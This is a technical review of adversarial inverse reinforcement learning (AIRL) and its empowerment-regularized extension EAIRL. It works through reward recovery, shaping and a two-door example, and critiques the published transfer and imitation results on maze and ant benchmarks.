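# Extensions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning: empowerment regularization, meta-learned rewards and f-divergence objectives

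## Learning a reward from demonstrations: how AIRL works

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrations that are assumed to be near-optimal for it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. Writing the reward function can be difficult, and demonstrations are often easier to obtain. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even putting a peg into a hole requires a complicated reward when the only input is camera images.

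Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) uses neural networks to learn a reward from demonstrations. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) train a classifier to tell the expert's data from the data of a policy in training, train the policy to fool the classifier, and then extract a reward from the classifier. Their main claim is that a new policy trained on this reward can achieve the expert's goal even when conditions differ from those in which AIRL learned the reward.

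Between 2018 and 2020, other groups modified the method. Some added a term to the objective, some made the reward depend on the expert's task, and some changed the measure of difference between expert and policy that training minimizes. Did these changes produce better rewards, or mostly better imitation of the expert? AIRL's derivation and experiments show why improving one may not improve the other.

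### Maximum-entropy IRL and its normalizer

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, dynamics (the probability of each next state s′ given state s and action a), a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and its return is the discounted sum of rewards. In IRL, the learner has demonstrations but not the true reward, r*.

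Behaviour underdetermines reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, the expert's included. And real demonstrators make mistakes, so there may be no interesting reward for which their behaviour is exactly optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with the mistakes by treating the expert as random in a particular way. In a deterministic environment, a path has probability

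P(path) = exp(total reward along the path) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the same exponential over every possible path. Two routes with equal reward are equally likely, and one more unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely. Fitting the reward then means finding the one under which the demonstrated paths are most probable.

The main computational difficulty is the normalizer Z, because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length and they can't all be listed. Ziebart and colleagues, working with a Pittsburgh road map of over 300,000 road segments and GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers, avoided listing the paths by passing sums backwards from state to state. Their method requires enumerating the states and knowing where each action leads. Neither is possible for a simulated robot with continuous joint angles and physics unknown to the learner.

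The gradient of the likelihood is the average gradient of the reward along expert paths minus the average along paths of a policy that is optimal for the current reward estimate. Finding that policy means solving a full reinforcement learning problem, and the reward estimate changes at every step. Guided cost learning, a 2016 method by Chelsea Finn and colleagues, trains one policy alongside the reward and reweights its samples to estimate the second average. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published the same year, trains a classifier against a policy but does not recover a reward. Once the policy matches the expert, the classifier outputs one half everywhere, so it can't be used to train anything else.

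One more piece of background is the form of the expert's policy. In the version of maximum-entropy IRL on which AIRL builds, the expert maximizes its return plus a bonus for the entropy, or randomness, of its own choices. Write Q(s, a) for what the expert can expect after taking a in s, later bonuses included, and V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a) for the "soft" value of a state, with the sum running over actions. The best policy is then

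π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

The difference Q − V is the soft advantage A(s, a), so a soft-optimal expert takes each action with probability exp(A(s, a)). Economists have long used the same model under another name. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves that this expert behaves exactly like a person who always picks the best option after a private random shock, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, is added to the value of each option, so no record of states and actions can distinguish the two.

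### The classifier and the policy

AIRL keeps the classifier-against-policy scheme and gives the classifier, or discriminator, a special form. For a state and an action it outputs the probability that they came from the expert:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s)).

Only f has parameters to fit. The other term, π(a|s), is the probability that the current policy assigns to that action, which the algorithm reads from the policy. The formula takes this form because, when two sources contribute equally to the data, the best possible classifier outputs one source's density divided by the sum of both. The policy's action probabilities are known exactly, and exp f stands in for the expert's.

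Training alternates. The algorithm runs the policy for a while, then adjusts f by logistic regression so that D goes up on expert data and down on the policy's. Then it improves the policy, with any reinforcement learning method, on the reward

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a|s).

The identity follows because D/(1 − D) is exp f divided by π. Averaged over the policy's own behaviour, −log π is an entropy bonus, so the policy is doing maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with f as its reward. Gleave and Toyer show that a gradient step on the classifier's loss, which doesn't require computing Z, can move f in the same direction as a step on the maximum-entropy likelihood. Their result assumes that the problem is undiscounted and deterministic, that f is already the soft advantage of some reward, and that π is the soft-optimal policy for that reward.

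Suppose the game reaches its equilibrium. The policy then equals the expert's policy π_E, no classifier can beat a coin toss, and D is one half everywhere. That forces exp f to equal π_E, so

f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) = A(s, a),

the expert's soft advantage.

Let ρ_E and ρ_π be the distributions of state-action pairs that the expert and the policy visit. For a fixed policy, the best classifier has f − log π = log(ρ_E/ρ_π), so before equilibrium f contains this log-ratio as well as log π. The log-ratio rewards the policy for visiting pairs that the expert visits more often than the policy does. Researchers later disagreed about which divergence between the two distributions AIRL minimizes in this way. At equilibrium the ratio is one and its logarithm is zero, so the signal that trained the policy is gone. But f then equals log π, which still varies across state-action pairs, so AIRL ends training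 with a learned reward and GAIL does not.

AIRL training is not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium. Gleave and Toyer add that f is not guaranteed to be the soft advantage of any reward along the way, and they offer their gradient result as an intuition for why AIRL often works. Fu and colleagues ran into a practical version of the problem. Because the classifier trains against the current policy, f can lose the signal it once gave to an earlier, worse policy. A reward taken from the end of training is then hard to optimize from scratch, because a new policy starts out with the very faults that f no longer helps correct. They partly fixed this by mixing samples from the previous 20 iterations into the classifier's training data. There is no proof that AIRL produces a stationary reward, meaning one that can be frozen and still used to train a new policy to the expert's behaviour.

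### Two doors

An advantage is a flawed reward even at a perfect equilibrium. We can show this with a very small decision problem.

An agent starts in state s and has two actions. Action L leads to room x, where the true reward is 0, and action R leads to room y, where it is 1. The episode then ends, and the discount factor γ is 1. For the soft-optimal expert, Q is 0 for L and 1 for R, and V(s) = log(1 + e) ≈ 1.313, so the expert takes R with probability e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.731.

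When f is an unrestricted function of state and action, AIRL reaches equilibrium at f = log π_E, which is −1.313 for L and −0.313 for R. These values differ by 1, as they should, and a new policy trained on them will reproduce the expert exactly.

If the doors are swapped so that L leads to y and R leads to x, the learned numbers don't change, because they belong to the actions. A policy trained on them still takes R, now the wrong door, with probability 0.731 and earns 0.269 on average. A soft-optimal agent with the true reward would favor L instead and earn 0.731 on average.

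This is an example of potential-based shaping, which assigns each state a number, its potential, and adds to the reward γ times the potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that shaping does not change the optimal policy and that, apart from rescaling by a positive factor, it is the only change guaranteed not to do so without further assumptions about the problem. Gleave and Toyer prove that shaping also preserves soft-optimal policies, although rescaling makes them more or less random. Demonstrations from one environment therefore cannot determine whether a learned reward includes shaping. The learned reward in the two-door problem does include it, since the values −1.313 and −0.313 come from shaping the true reward with V as the potential, where V is 0 at x, 1 at y and 1.313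 at s.

Shaping by itself does not break transfer. If the reward uses the potential of the state the agent reaches, swapping the doors also swaps the potentials, and the reward remains correct. Gleave and Toyer's theorem holds for all dynamics. Transfer fails when the reward depends only on state and action and includes the potential of the state to which the action led before the swap. The reward for R, for example, still includes the value of room y after R no longer leads there.

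### Giving the shaping a place of its own

Fu and colleagues' remedy is to split f into parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here g is the learned reward, which takes only the current state as input, and h is a learned potential. The potential is meant to capture the shaping so that g doesn't include it.

In the two-door problem one can check this by hand. The data include the step into a room and the step out of it to the end of the episode. There is only one thing to do in a room, so the expert does it with probability 1, and f must be log 1 = 0 there:

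g(x) + h(end) − h(x) = 0
g(y) + h(end) − h(y) = 0

At the start, f must match the two log-probabilities:

g(s) + h(x) − h(s) = −1.313
g(s) + h(y) − h(s) = −0.313

Subtracting the equations for the start gives h(y) − h(x) = 1. Subtracting the equations for the rooms gives g(y) − g(x) = h(y) − h(x), so g(y) − g(x) = 1, which is the true difference. If we swap the doors and train a new policy on g, the policy takes L with probability 0.731.

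Two details of this calculation matter in larger problems. The first is the step out of the room. Without it, the equations determine only h(y) − h(x), and g could be flat, with the potential h accounting for the entire reward. So it matters how an implementation treats the end of an episode. Gleave and Toyer note that AIRL's loss leaves out the absorbing state that follows the last step, so AIRL cannot learn a reward for that state. The second detail is that g(s) remains undetermined. Because no step in the data leads into s, h(s) can cancel any amount added to g(s). This does no harm as long as every episode passes through s exactly once.

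Fu and colleagues show that at AIRL's optimum, g equals r* plus a constant and h equals V plus a constant if the true reward depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic and "decomposable". Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. Linking is also transitive, so if u is linked to v and v to w, then u is linked to w. The dynamics are decomposable if every state is linked to every other.

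The proof is short. At the optimum, g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) has to equal the advantage, r*(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). Collect everything about s on the left and everything about s′ on the right:

(g(s) − h(s)) − (r*(s) − V(s)) = γ(V(s′) − h(s′)).

The left side does not depend on the agent's action, so V − h must have the same value at every state that s can lead to. If chains of links connect all the states, then V − h is constant, and so is g − r*.

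Gleave and Toyer give examples where the condition fails. In one, two states lead only to each other. No state leads to both, so they are not linked. In another, a robot on a checkerboard has to move one square at every step. It can reach only black squares from a white one and only white squares from a black one, so squares are linked to others of the same colour but never to those of the other colour. AIRL could then return the true reward plus a fixed bonus on all white squares. The bonus doesn't affect the robot's behaviour while it has to keep alternating colours, but if the robot is allowed to stand still, the bonus gives it a reason to stay on white. Adding a "stay" action to the training environment makes both examples decomposable.

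Fu and colleagues state that all the environments in their experiments satisfy the condition. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether it holds in standard benchmarks such as the robots simulated in the MuJoCo physics engine. One of AIRL's main experiments uses MuJoCo, and there it seems fair to treat the theorem as a motivation for the design of g and h, and to rely on the experiments for evidence.

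Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled, with respect to a set of dynamics, if it gives the same optimal policy as r* under every dynamics in the set. Under decomposability and with a state-only r*, they prove that any state-only reward that reproduces the expert's policy in the training environment is disentangled for all dynamics, since it can differ from r* only by a constant. They also state a converse, that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must depend on the state alone. This is correct for rewards that depend on state and action. If all actions in a state s lead to the same place, the true reward leaves the agent indifferent between them, so the learned reward must give them all the same value. The converse fails for rewards that can also depend on the next state, because the true reward plus shaping computed from the actual next state is also disentangled for all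 dynamics.

The assumption about r* needs the most care. The theorems don't cover a true reward that depends on the agent's actions, such as a penalty for effort, and g(s) cannot express such a reward directly. The assumption of deterministic transitions also matters. Gleave and Toyer describe an agent that can take a long, certain road to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that leads half the time to the goal and half the time to a state worth −100. If one multiplies transition probabilities into the path formula of maximum-entropy IRL, the model treats the shortcut's good outcome as something the agent can choose almost at will, with a penalty of log 2. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a three-state example showing that when transitions are random, recovery can fail even if decomposability holds.

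### Imitation, recovery and transfer

The two-door problem has a reward that is perfect by one standard but useless by another, so we should be precise about what each score measures.

Imitation performance is the true return, in the training environment, of the policy that trained alongside the reward. It is the easiest measure to obtain and the least informative about the reward. On their project page, Fu, Luo and Levine complain that IRL rewards are traditionally evaluated in the environment where they were learned, which they liken to "testing on your training set". A policy can even look competent when its reward contains no information from an expert. Gleave and Toyer cite a finding by Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues that a constant positive reward until the fall is enough to produce such behaviour in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls.

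Reward recovery is how closely g matches r*, up to changes that leave optimal behaviour the same. Measuring it directly requires knowing r* and having few enough states to compare the two functions. Fu and colleagues did this on randomly generated problems with 16 states and 4 actions, in which the agent receives a reward of 1 for acting from one particular state and nothing elsewhere. State-only AIRL recovered that reward. With a state-action reward, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage, as the theory predicts. When they optimized each learned reward again under new dynamics, the state-only reward did as well as the true one, and the state-action reward did only marginally better than acting at random.

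That last step is a re-optimization test, in which one freezes the learned reward, trains a new policy on it from scratch, and scores the policy with r*. If nothing else has changed, the test shows whether the reward is stationary. If the dynamics, the agent's body or the layout has changed, success is transfer. Transfer is only indirect evidence of recovery, because a reward can be wrong in states that the new policy never needs to visit. A correct reward can also fail the test if reinforcement learning doesn't find a good policy for it.

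### The maze and the ant

Fu and colleagues devised two transfer tests for larger problems. Both became standard, and Zhang and colleagues were still building on them in 2024. In the maze test, a point moving in two dimensions has to reach a goal. During training, a wall forces it to go around on the left. At test time, that route is blocked and the opening is on the right. In the ant test, a simulated four-legged robot learns to run forwards. Fu and colleagues then shrink and disable two of its front legs, so its old gait no longer works and it needs a new one.

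All the experiments used trust region policy optimization (TRPO) to train the policy, and the results are averaged over five runs. The comparison includes GAN-GCL, an earlier method from Finn and colleagues whose classifier judges whole trajectories, and a policy trained directly on the true reward to show what was achievable. The scores are true returns in the changed environment, so higher is better.

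| What the new environment receives | Maze, wall moved | Ant, two legs disabled |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL, the trained policy itself | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, state-only AIRL does nearly as well as the true reward. On the ant, it scores 130.3, about two fifths of what the true reward achieves. The ant did learn to turn to face the right way and crawl with its hind legs, which it learned with no other method. The final returns alone are not enough to determine whether the shortfall arose because g was wrong or because it was hard to optimize.

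The comparison that supports the theory is between AIRL's two versions, which use the same algorithm, policy optimizer and demonstrations but differ in whether g may depend on the action. On the ant, this difference alone changes the score from −41.4 to 130.3. The GAIL row is weaker evidence because GAIL has no reward to re-optimize. Fu and colleagues therefore transferred its policy without retraining it on the new body, so its failure is unsurprising.

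Restricting the reward to states lowered AIRL's scores on ordinary imitation benchmarks, which Fu and colleagues ran with 50 demonstrations and no change of environment. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, AIRL scored 1839.8 with a state-action reward and 891.9 with a state-only reward, compared with 1811.2 for the expert and 1642.8 for GAIL. If a random policy's score of −988.4 is 0% and the expert's is 100%, the state-only version reaches about 67% and the state-action version about 101%. State-only AIRL also scored lower on the other tasks, but by smaller margins: 1089.3 against 1238.6 on the intact ant, and 136.4 against 139.1 on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot.

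The reason the score drops most on HalfCheetah is not obvious. The usual reward for that task includes a penalty for effort, which depends on the action and so violates the theorem's assumption about r*, but the ant's usual reward includes such a penalty too. AIRL's two best-known results, matching the expert on HalfCheetah and getting the disabled ant moving again, come from different versions of the method. The first version is the kind that failed on the disabled ant, and the second reached only about half of the expert's score on HalfCheetah.

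## Empowerment as a regularizer: EAIRL

In *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018) wanted one method to match AIRL's best results in both transfer and imitation, using a reward that depends on the action and still works when conditions change.

Empowerment-regularized adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (EAIRL) keeps AIRL's classifier but replaces its learned potential h with an estimate of empowerment. Empowerment measures how much influence an agent's actions have over the next state. The same estimate also enters a regularizer, a penalty meant to stop the policy from fitting the demonstrations too closely.

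On the disabled ant, EAIRL's reward led to a score about twice as high as state-only AIRL's. But the published equations don't explain this difference, and in the two-door problem they produce a reward that sends the agent back to the wrong door.

### The case for rewards that depend on actions

A state-only g cannot penalize actions. Qureshi and colleagues object that the reward in most locomotion tasks includes such a penalty, because high torques are undesirable or dangerous on real machines.

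A variant of the two-door problem shows how much damage this can do. Suppose opening door R takes effort worth 1.2. R is then worth 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, L is still worth 0, and the expert slightly prefers L. State-only AIRL can only attribute this preference to the rooms, so it learns g(x) − g(y) = 0.2 and rates the empty room above the one with the reward. If we swap the doors, a policy trained on g takes R 55% of the time, losing 1.2 each time to reach the empty room. Its average return is −0.21, compared with 0.78 for a soft-optimal agent with the true reward.

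The obvious remedy is to give g the action as an input, which AIRL allows, but the resulting state-action reward failed on the ant. An unconstrained h leaves too many solutions. At equilibrium in a deterministic environment, g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s) must equal the expert's advantage. Setting h = V and g = r* satisfies this, but so does setting h to zero and g to the whole advantage. The classifier's loss does not favour the first solution over the second.

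Qureshi and colleagues object to this freedom too. They think AIRL gets little benefit from reward shaping because it imposes no structure on h. They also argue that a policy trained only to reduce its divergence from the demonstrations settles into narrow, "localized" behaviour, and that a classifier comparing the expert with such a policy learns a reward that doesn't generalize. They hope empowerment will solve both problems by giving the potential a definite meaning and keeping the policy's behaviour broad.

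### Empowerment and how to estimate it

Mutual information is the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The empowerment of a state is the largest mutual information that an agent can create there between its actions and the state that follows:

Φ(s) = max over w of I(a; s′ | s),

where w(a|s) is a distribution over actions. Klyubin and colleagues introduced the idea in 2005. Christoph Salge, Cornelius Glackin and Daniel Polani, in *Empowerment* (2013), describe it as a channel capacity, with the agent's actions as the input to the channel and its later sensor readings as the output.

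Mohamed and Rezende (2015) show in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that, in a deterministic environment, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach within the chosen horizon. In the two-door problem, the agent can reach two rooms from s, so Φ(s) = log 2 ≈ 0.693. Each room has only one way out, so Φ(x) = Φ(y) = 0.

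Empowerment depends a good deal on the horizon. Mohamed and Rezende used sequences of five actions, and in their grid rooms empowerment peaked at the centre of a large room and near the doors between two rooms. EAIRL uses a horizon of only one action. In a grid room with five actions (four moves and staying put), one-step empowerment is log 5 in every cell that doesn't touch a wall, so it is the same at the centre of the room as in such a cell near the edge.

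Computing empowerment exactly requires enumerating the states, which is impossible for a robot with continuous joint angles. Mohamed and Rezende therefore maximize a lower bound. They start by writing the mutual information as a difference of two entropies,

I(a; s′ | s) = H(a|s) − H(a|s, s′),

which is the uncertainty about the action before seeing where it led, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The second term depends on p(a|s, s′), the true probability of each action given the states before and after it. This distribution is unknown, so they replace it with an inverse model q(a|s, s′), a network that guesses the action from the two states. A wrong guess can only lower the average log-probability, by exactly the KL divergence from p to q. Since that divergence is never negative,

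I(a; s′ | s) ≥ E[−log w(a|s) + log q(a|s, s′)].

There are now two things to improve in turn. Improving q is supervised learning, because the agent knows which action it took. To improve w with q held fixed, let u(s, a) be the average of log q(a|s, s′) over the next states that a can lead to. The right-hand side is then an entropy bonus plus the average of u, the same trade-off that a soft-optimal expert faces, and the solution has the same form:

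w*(a|s) = exp(β u(s, a)) / Z(s), with Z(s) = Σ exp(β u(s, a)),

the sum running over actions. The constant β sets the weight of the entropy. Mohamed and Rezende need it because maximizing the bound over w can be ill-posed in continuous problems (a Gaussian w can grow ever wider), so they cap the entropy of w. Putting w* back into the weighted bound leaves

Φ(s) = (1/β) log Z(s).

Z is as hard to compute here as in maximum-entropy IRL, so Mohamed and Rezende avoid computing it. Taking logarithms of w* gives log w*(a|s) + log Z(s) = β u(s, a). They therefore train a normalized distribution over actions and a number for each state so that the sum of the log-probability and that number approaches β log q. The number then approximates log Z. They compared the results with exact calculations in environments of at most 400 states, and in the two-room environment the estimates and exact values had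 a correlation of 1.00.

EAIRL takes over this scheme with the loss

l_I(s, a, s′) = |β log q(a|s, s′) − log π(a|s) − Φ(s)|^p,

where p is 1 or 2. Strictly, the last term should be βΦ(s), but Qureshi and colleagues set β to 1 in every experiment, so the difference doesn't matter.

### One round of training

EAIRL trains four networks at once. In each round, the algorithm

1. runs the policy π and records its transitions (s, a, s′);
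2. updates the inverse model q to reduce the squared error between the action it predicts and the action the policy took;
3. updates Φ to reduce l_I on the same transitions;
4. updates the reward g(s, a) by training AIRL's classifier, with f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γΦ′(s′) − Φ(s);
5. updates the policy to increase f − log π, as in AIRL, while keeping l_I small. A weight λ_I sets the strength of this penalty.

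Φ′ is a copy of Φ that the algorithm updates only every five rounds in the transfer experiments and every two in the imitation experiments. Deep Q-learning uses the same technique to give a network a stable target.

Two of the printed formulas appear to contain typographical errors. The policy objective adds the penalty, although the text describes minimizing it. Yoo and Seo (2022) subtract the penalty in *Learning Multi-Task Transferable Rewards via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which extends EAIRL. The classifier's objective has a misplaced bracket, so it does not match the logistic regression described in the text.

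Only the classifier receives the expert's data. Φ learns from the policy's transitions alone, so the demonstrations can affect it only by changing what the policy does.

Φ is also not quite empowerment, because it estimates the information that EAIRL's policy creates, which may be less than the most that any policy could create. In the original scheme, w is used only to measure a state, and the agent normally acts according to another policy. Salge, Glackin and Polani make the same distinction. Mohamed and Rezende mention acting with w as an option but warn that its behaviour has a large variance. EAIRL uses one policy, π, for both purposes. For a fixed policy, the Φ(s) that minimizes the squared version of l_I is the average of log q − log π over the policy's own actions, which is the lower bound evaluated at w = π.

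*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls the maximum "potential" empowerment and the amount that a given policy achieves "effective" empowerment. According to *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the inverse-model estimate is at most the policy's own mutual information, which is at most the true empowerment. The last two are equal only when the policy reaches the channel's capacity. In the two-door problem, the expert's policy gives Φ(s) = 0.582 instead of 0.693, because an agent that takes R 73% of the time produces less mutual information than one that takes each action equally often.

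### The reward at the optimum

If EAIRL reaches the same equilibrium as AIRL, with the policy equal to the expert's, f must again be the expert's advantage. In a deterministic environment this means

g(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = r*(s, a) + γV(s′) − V(s),

and solving for g gives

g(s, a) = r*(s, a) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)].

So the learned reward is the true reward plus shaping with the potential V − Φ. Because g receives only s and a, the s′ in this formula is the state the action led to during training. The shaping reduces to a constant if empowerment differs from the expert's value function by a constant, and in general only then.

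It's hard to see why empowerment should equal V. V depends on the reward, while empowerment is a property of the dynamics. If we move the reward from room y to room x, V changes and empowerment stays the same, so empowerment cannot match V in both cases. AIRL's h can become V, and under the theorem's assumptions it does. EAIRL instead fixes the potential at a different function.

In the two-door problem the classifier needs f = −1.313 for L and −0.313 for R. Subtracting the shaping term, which is 0 − 0.693 for both doors, leaves

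g(s, L) = −0.620 and g(s, R) = 0.380.

In the rooms, g is zero. The difference of 1 between the doors is correct, but g still assigns it to the actions, so after a swap g favours the wrong door, as AIRL's unrestricted reward did. Using 0.582 for Φ(s) instead of 0.693 lowers g for both doors by 0.111 and changes nothing else. The example also shows why EAIRL needs a reward that depends on the action: Φ is the same in both rooms, so a state-only g would have to take two different values at s.

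Empowerment could still be a rough substitute for value, but the theorems that connect the two do so on average over many rewards. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) considers a person who acts near-optimally for a reward drawn uniformly from a large set, in an environment where every state is reachable. For long enough horizons, the person's effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the square of the average reward they achieve. Ji and colleagues similarly prove that, in problems with finitely many states, a state's potential empowerment is a lower bound on how well an agent starting there can adapt to an unknown reward, provided the distribution of rewards favours no direction.

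Inverse reinforcement learning concerns a single reward, which is the most lopsided possible distribution over rewards. Ji and colleagues show that when the distribution is lopsided, an empowered state may allow no adaptation at all. In continuous state spaces, like the ant's, a state can have unlimited empowerment and allow arbitrarily little adaptation. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, construct environments in which the most empowering option gives a person great influence over things that are irrelevant to all of their goals. They also compare empowerment with two goal-based measures in random one-step environments. The scores were correlated, but the highest-scoring state was the same only about half the time.

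### What the penalty does to the policy

The calculation above assumed that the policy ends up equal to the expert's, but EAIRL's policy doesn't have to. When the two policies are equal, AIRL's part of the reward is zero, while the penalty l_I generally still pulls the policy away from the expert's.

Qureshi and colleagues say that it pulls towards empowered states, and they give a derivation in an appendix. They use the absolute-error version of l_I and treat −l_I as part of the policy's reward. Suppose first that log q is larger than log π + Φ(s), so that the absolute value changes nothing. The terms in Φ are then

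γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + Φ(s) = γΦ(s′).

The last Φ(s) on the left comes from the penalty and cancels the one from the shaping, leaving a bonus for reaching an empowered state.

To remove the absolute value, the appendix assumes that l_I is positive. But an absolute value is positive whenever it isn't zero, so this doesn't determine the sign of the expression inside. If log q is smaller than log π + Φ(s), the penalty contributes −Φ(s), and the terms become

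γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) − Φ(s) = γΦ(s′) − 2Φ(s).

Over an episode, the first version adds the discounted empowerment of every state after the initial one to the agent's return, which makes the agent seek empowerment. The second version subtracts the same amount, so the agent avoids empowerment.

The Φ(s) that minimizes the absolute error is the median of log q − log π over the policy's actions, so once Φ fits well, the expression inside the absolute value should be negative about as often as it is positive. The Φ(s) terms from the penalty then roughly cancel, leaving the ordinary shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which does not affect the optimal policy.

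The cancellation in the appendix is complete only when λ_I is 1. With any other value, the favourable sign gives ordinary shaping plus a bonus of λ_I times Φ(s). Qureshi and colleagues set λ_I to 1 when learning rewards for transfer and to 0.001 in the imitation experiments. At 0.001, there was almost no incentive to seek empowerment, even under the appendix's assumption.

The paper also treats two ways of applying the penalty as interchangeable. Algorithm 1 differentiates l_I directly with respect to the policy's parameters, while the appendix subtracts l_I from the reward. In the two-door problem, these push the policy in opposite directions. The room always reveals which door the agent took, so log q = 0 and l_I is |log π(a|s) + Φ(s)|. At the expert's policy, with Φ(s) = log 2, this is 0.380 for R and 0.620 for L. Reducing both values directly moves the policy towards an even choice, where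 both are zero. Subtracting them from the reward penalizes L more than R, which moves the policy further towards R. If the expression inside l_I did have the same sign for every action, the direct gradient would average to zero, because the gradient of log π averages to zero over actions drawn from π.

To see the effect on the learned reward, suppose that the policy settles at some probability P of taking R and that the classifier is the best possible one for that policy. At s, f must still equal log π_E, so g(s, L) and g(s, R) don't change. But the expert and the policy now visit the rooms at different rates, and g in each room is the logarithm of the expert's rate divided by the policy's. If P = 0.5, for example, then g(x) = −0.620 and g(y) = 0.380, which gives the correct difference of 1.

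The mistake at the doors remains, however. If we swap the doors and retrain, going through R earns 0.380 − 0.620 and going through L earns −0.620 + 0.380, so the new policy is indifferent. The same calculation for other values of P shows that the new policy takes R with probability P. With the update in Algorithm 1, P lies between 0.5 and 0.731, so the penalty weakens the wrong preference but never reverses it. With the update in the appendix, P is above 0.731 and the preference gets stronger.

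This gives some support to Qureshi and colleagues' second complaint. A policy that behaves in more varied ways than the expert lets the classifier learn about the rooms themselves, which a perfect imitator would not. But any source of extra randomness would do the same, so the argument isn't specific to empowerment.

### Transfer and imitation results

Qureshi and colleagues repeated AIRL's maze and ant tests, running every method with five random seeds. The table gives the mean true return and the standard deviation. The expert is a policy trained on the true reward.

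| Reward | Maze, wall moved | Ant, two legs disabled |
|---|---|---|
| True reward (expert) | −4.98 ± 0.29 | 432.66 ± 14.38 |
| EAIRL, state-action | −7.01 ± 0.61 | 348.43 ± 43.17 |
| AIRL, state-only | −8.07 ± 0.50 | 175.51 ± 27.31 |
| AIRL, state-action | −19.28 ± 2.03 | 46.12 ± 14.37 |

On the ant task, EAIRL reaches 81% of the expert's score and state-only AIRL reaches 41%, close to the 40% that Fu and colleagues found. This gap is much larger than the spread between seeds. In the maze, EAIRL's lead is less impressive, at about one point with standard deviations of about half a point.

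According to Qureshi and colleagues, the state-only reward underperforms on the ant because it lacks the penalty for high torques. They report that the ant moves aggressively and sometimes flips over after a few steps. This explanation may be right, but they report no run with the torque penalty removed from the true reward, which would have tested it. Access to the action can't be the whole explanation, because state-action AIRL also had it and scored only 46.

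EAIRL differs from state-action AIRL mainly in replacing the free potential h with Φ and adding the penalty l_I to the policy's objective. The paper includes no ablation that separates these changes. One could train with Φ in the classifier and λ_I = 0, or with a free h and the penalty switched on. Comparing EAIRL with state-action AIRL under a larger entropy bonus would also help test whether broader behaviour alone improves the reward. Without such runs, the ant result is evidence for EAIRL as a whole but not for empowerment in particular.

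The imitation experiments used 20 expert demonstrations and no change of environment.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Swimmer | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2139.8 | 935.1 | 76.2 | −100.1 |
| GAIL | 1880.1 | 738.7 | 50.2 | −116.0 |
| EAIRL | 1870.1 | 641.1 | 49.6 | −116.3 |
| AIRL, state-action | 1826.3 | 645.9 | 49.5 | −118.1 |
| AIRL, state-only | 121.1 | 271.3 | 33.2 | −134.8 |

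EAIRL and state-action AIRL perform similarly on all four tasks, and GAIL does slightly or clearly better than both on each. So EAIRL did not improve imitation, and with λ_I at 0.001 there was little reason to expect it to.

The two tables also come from different settings. For imitation, Qureshi and colleagues reduced λ_I from 1 to 0.001 and the weight of the entropy bonus from 0.1 to 0.001 to make the policy converge faster. They don't report how well the policy imitated the expert under the transfer settings, or how well a reward learned under the imitation settings transferred. They wanted one method for both tasks, but it would take one more experiment to show that a single configuration of EAIRL can do both.

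The state-only baseline results are somewhat suspect. On HalfCheetah, the baseline reached 6% of the expert's score here but 49% in Fu and colleagues' experiments, which used 50 demonstrations. On the intact ant, it scored less than half as much as the state-action version, whereas Fu and colleagues had found a gap of about 12%. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that state-only AIRL "fails to recover a policy", which is much harsher than the earlier results support.

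AIRL's scores seem to be difficult to reproduce. *f-IRL* (2020), which introduced another method for learning transferable rewards, reports that it could not match AIRL's published performance on the disabled ant, and it uses the numbers from Fu and colleagues instead. Qureshi and colleagues ran AIRL themselves with its suggested settings and got a share of the expert's score similar to the published one. That makes their comparison on the ant more credible than the one on HalfCheetah.

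### Later tests and uses

Qureshi and colleagues released code for the ant experiment, adapted from the *inverse rl* repository, but there are few independent tests of EAIRL. The most useful one comes from Yoo and Seo, who studied long tasks made up of several sub-tasks, such as reaching for a block, gripping it and lifting it. Their method, SEAIRL, infers a sub-task variable from unlabelled demonstrations and conditions the reward, policy, inverse model and empowerment on it. They compared SEAIRL with EAIRL, GAIL and DIGAIL, a version of GAIL that also infers sub-tasks.

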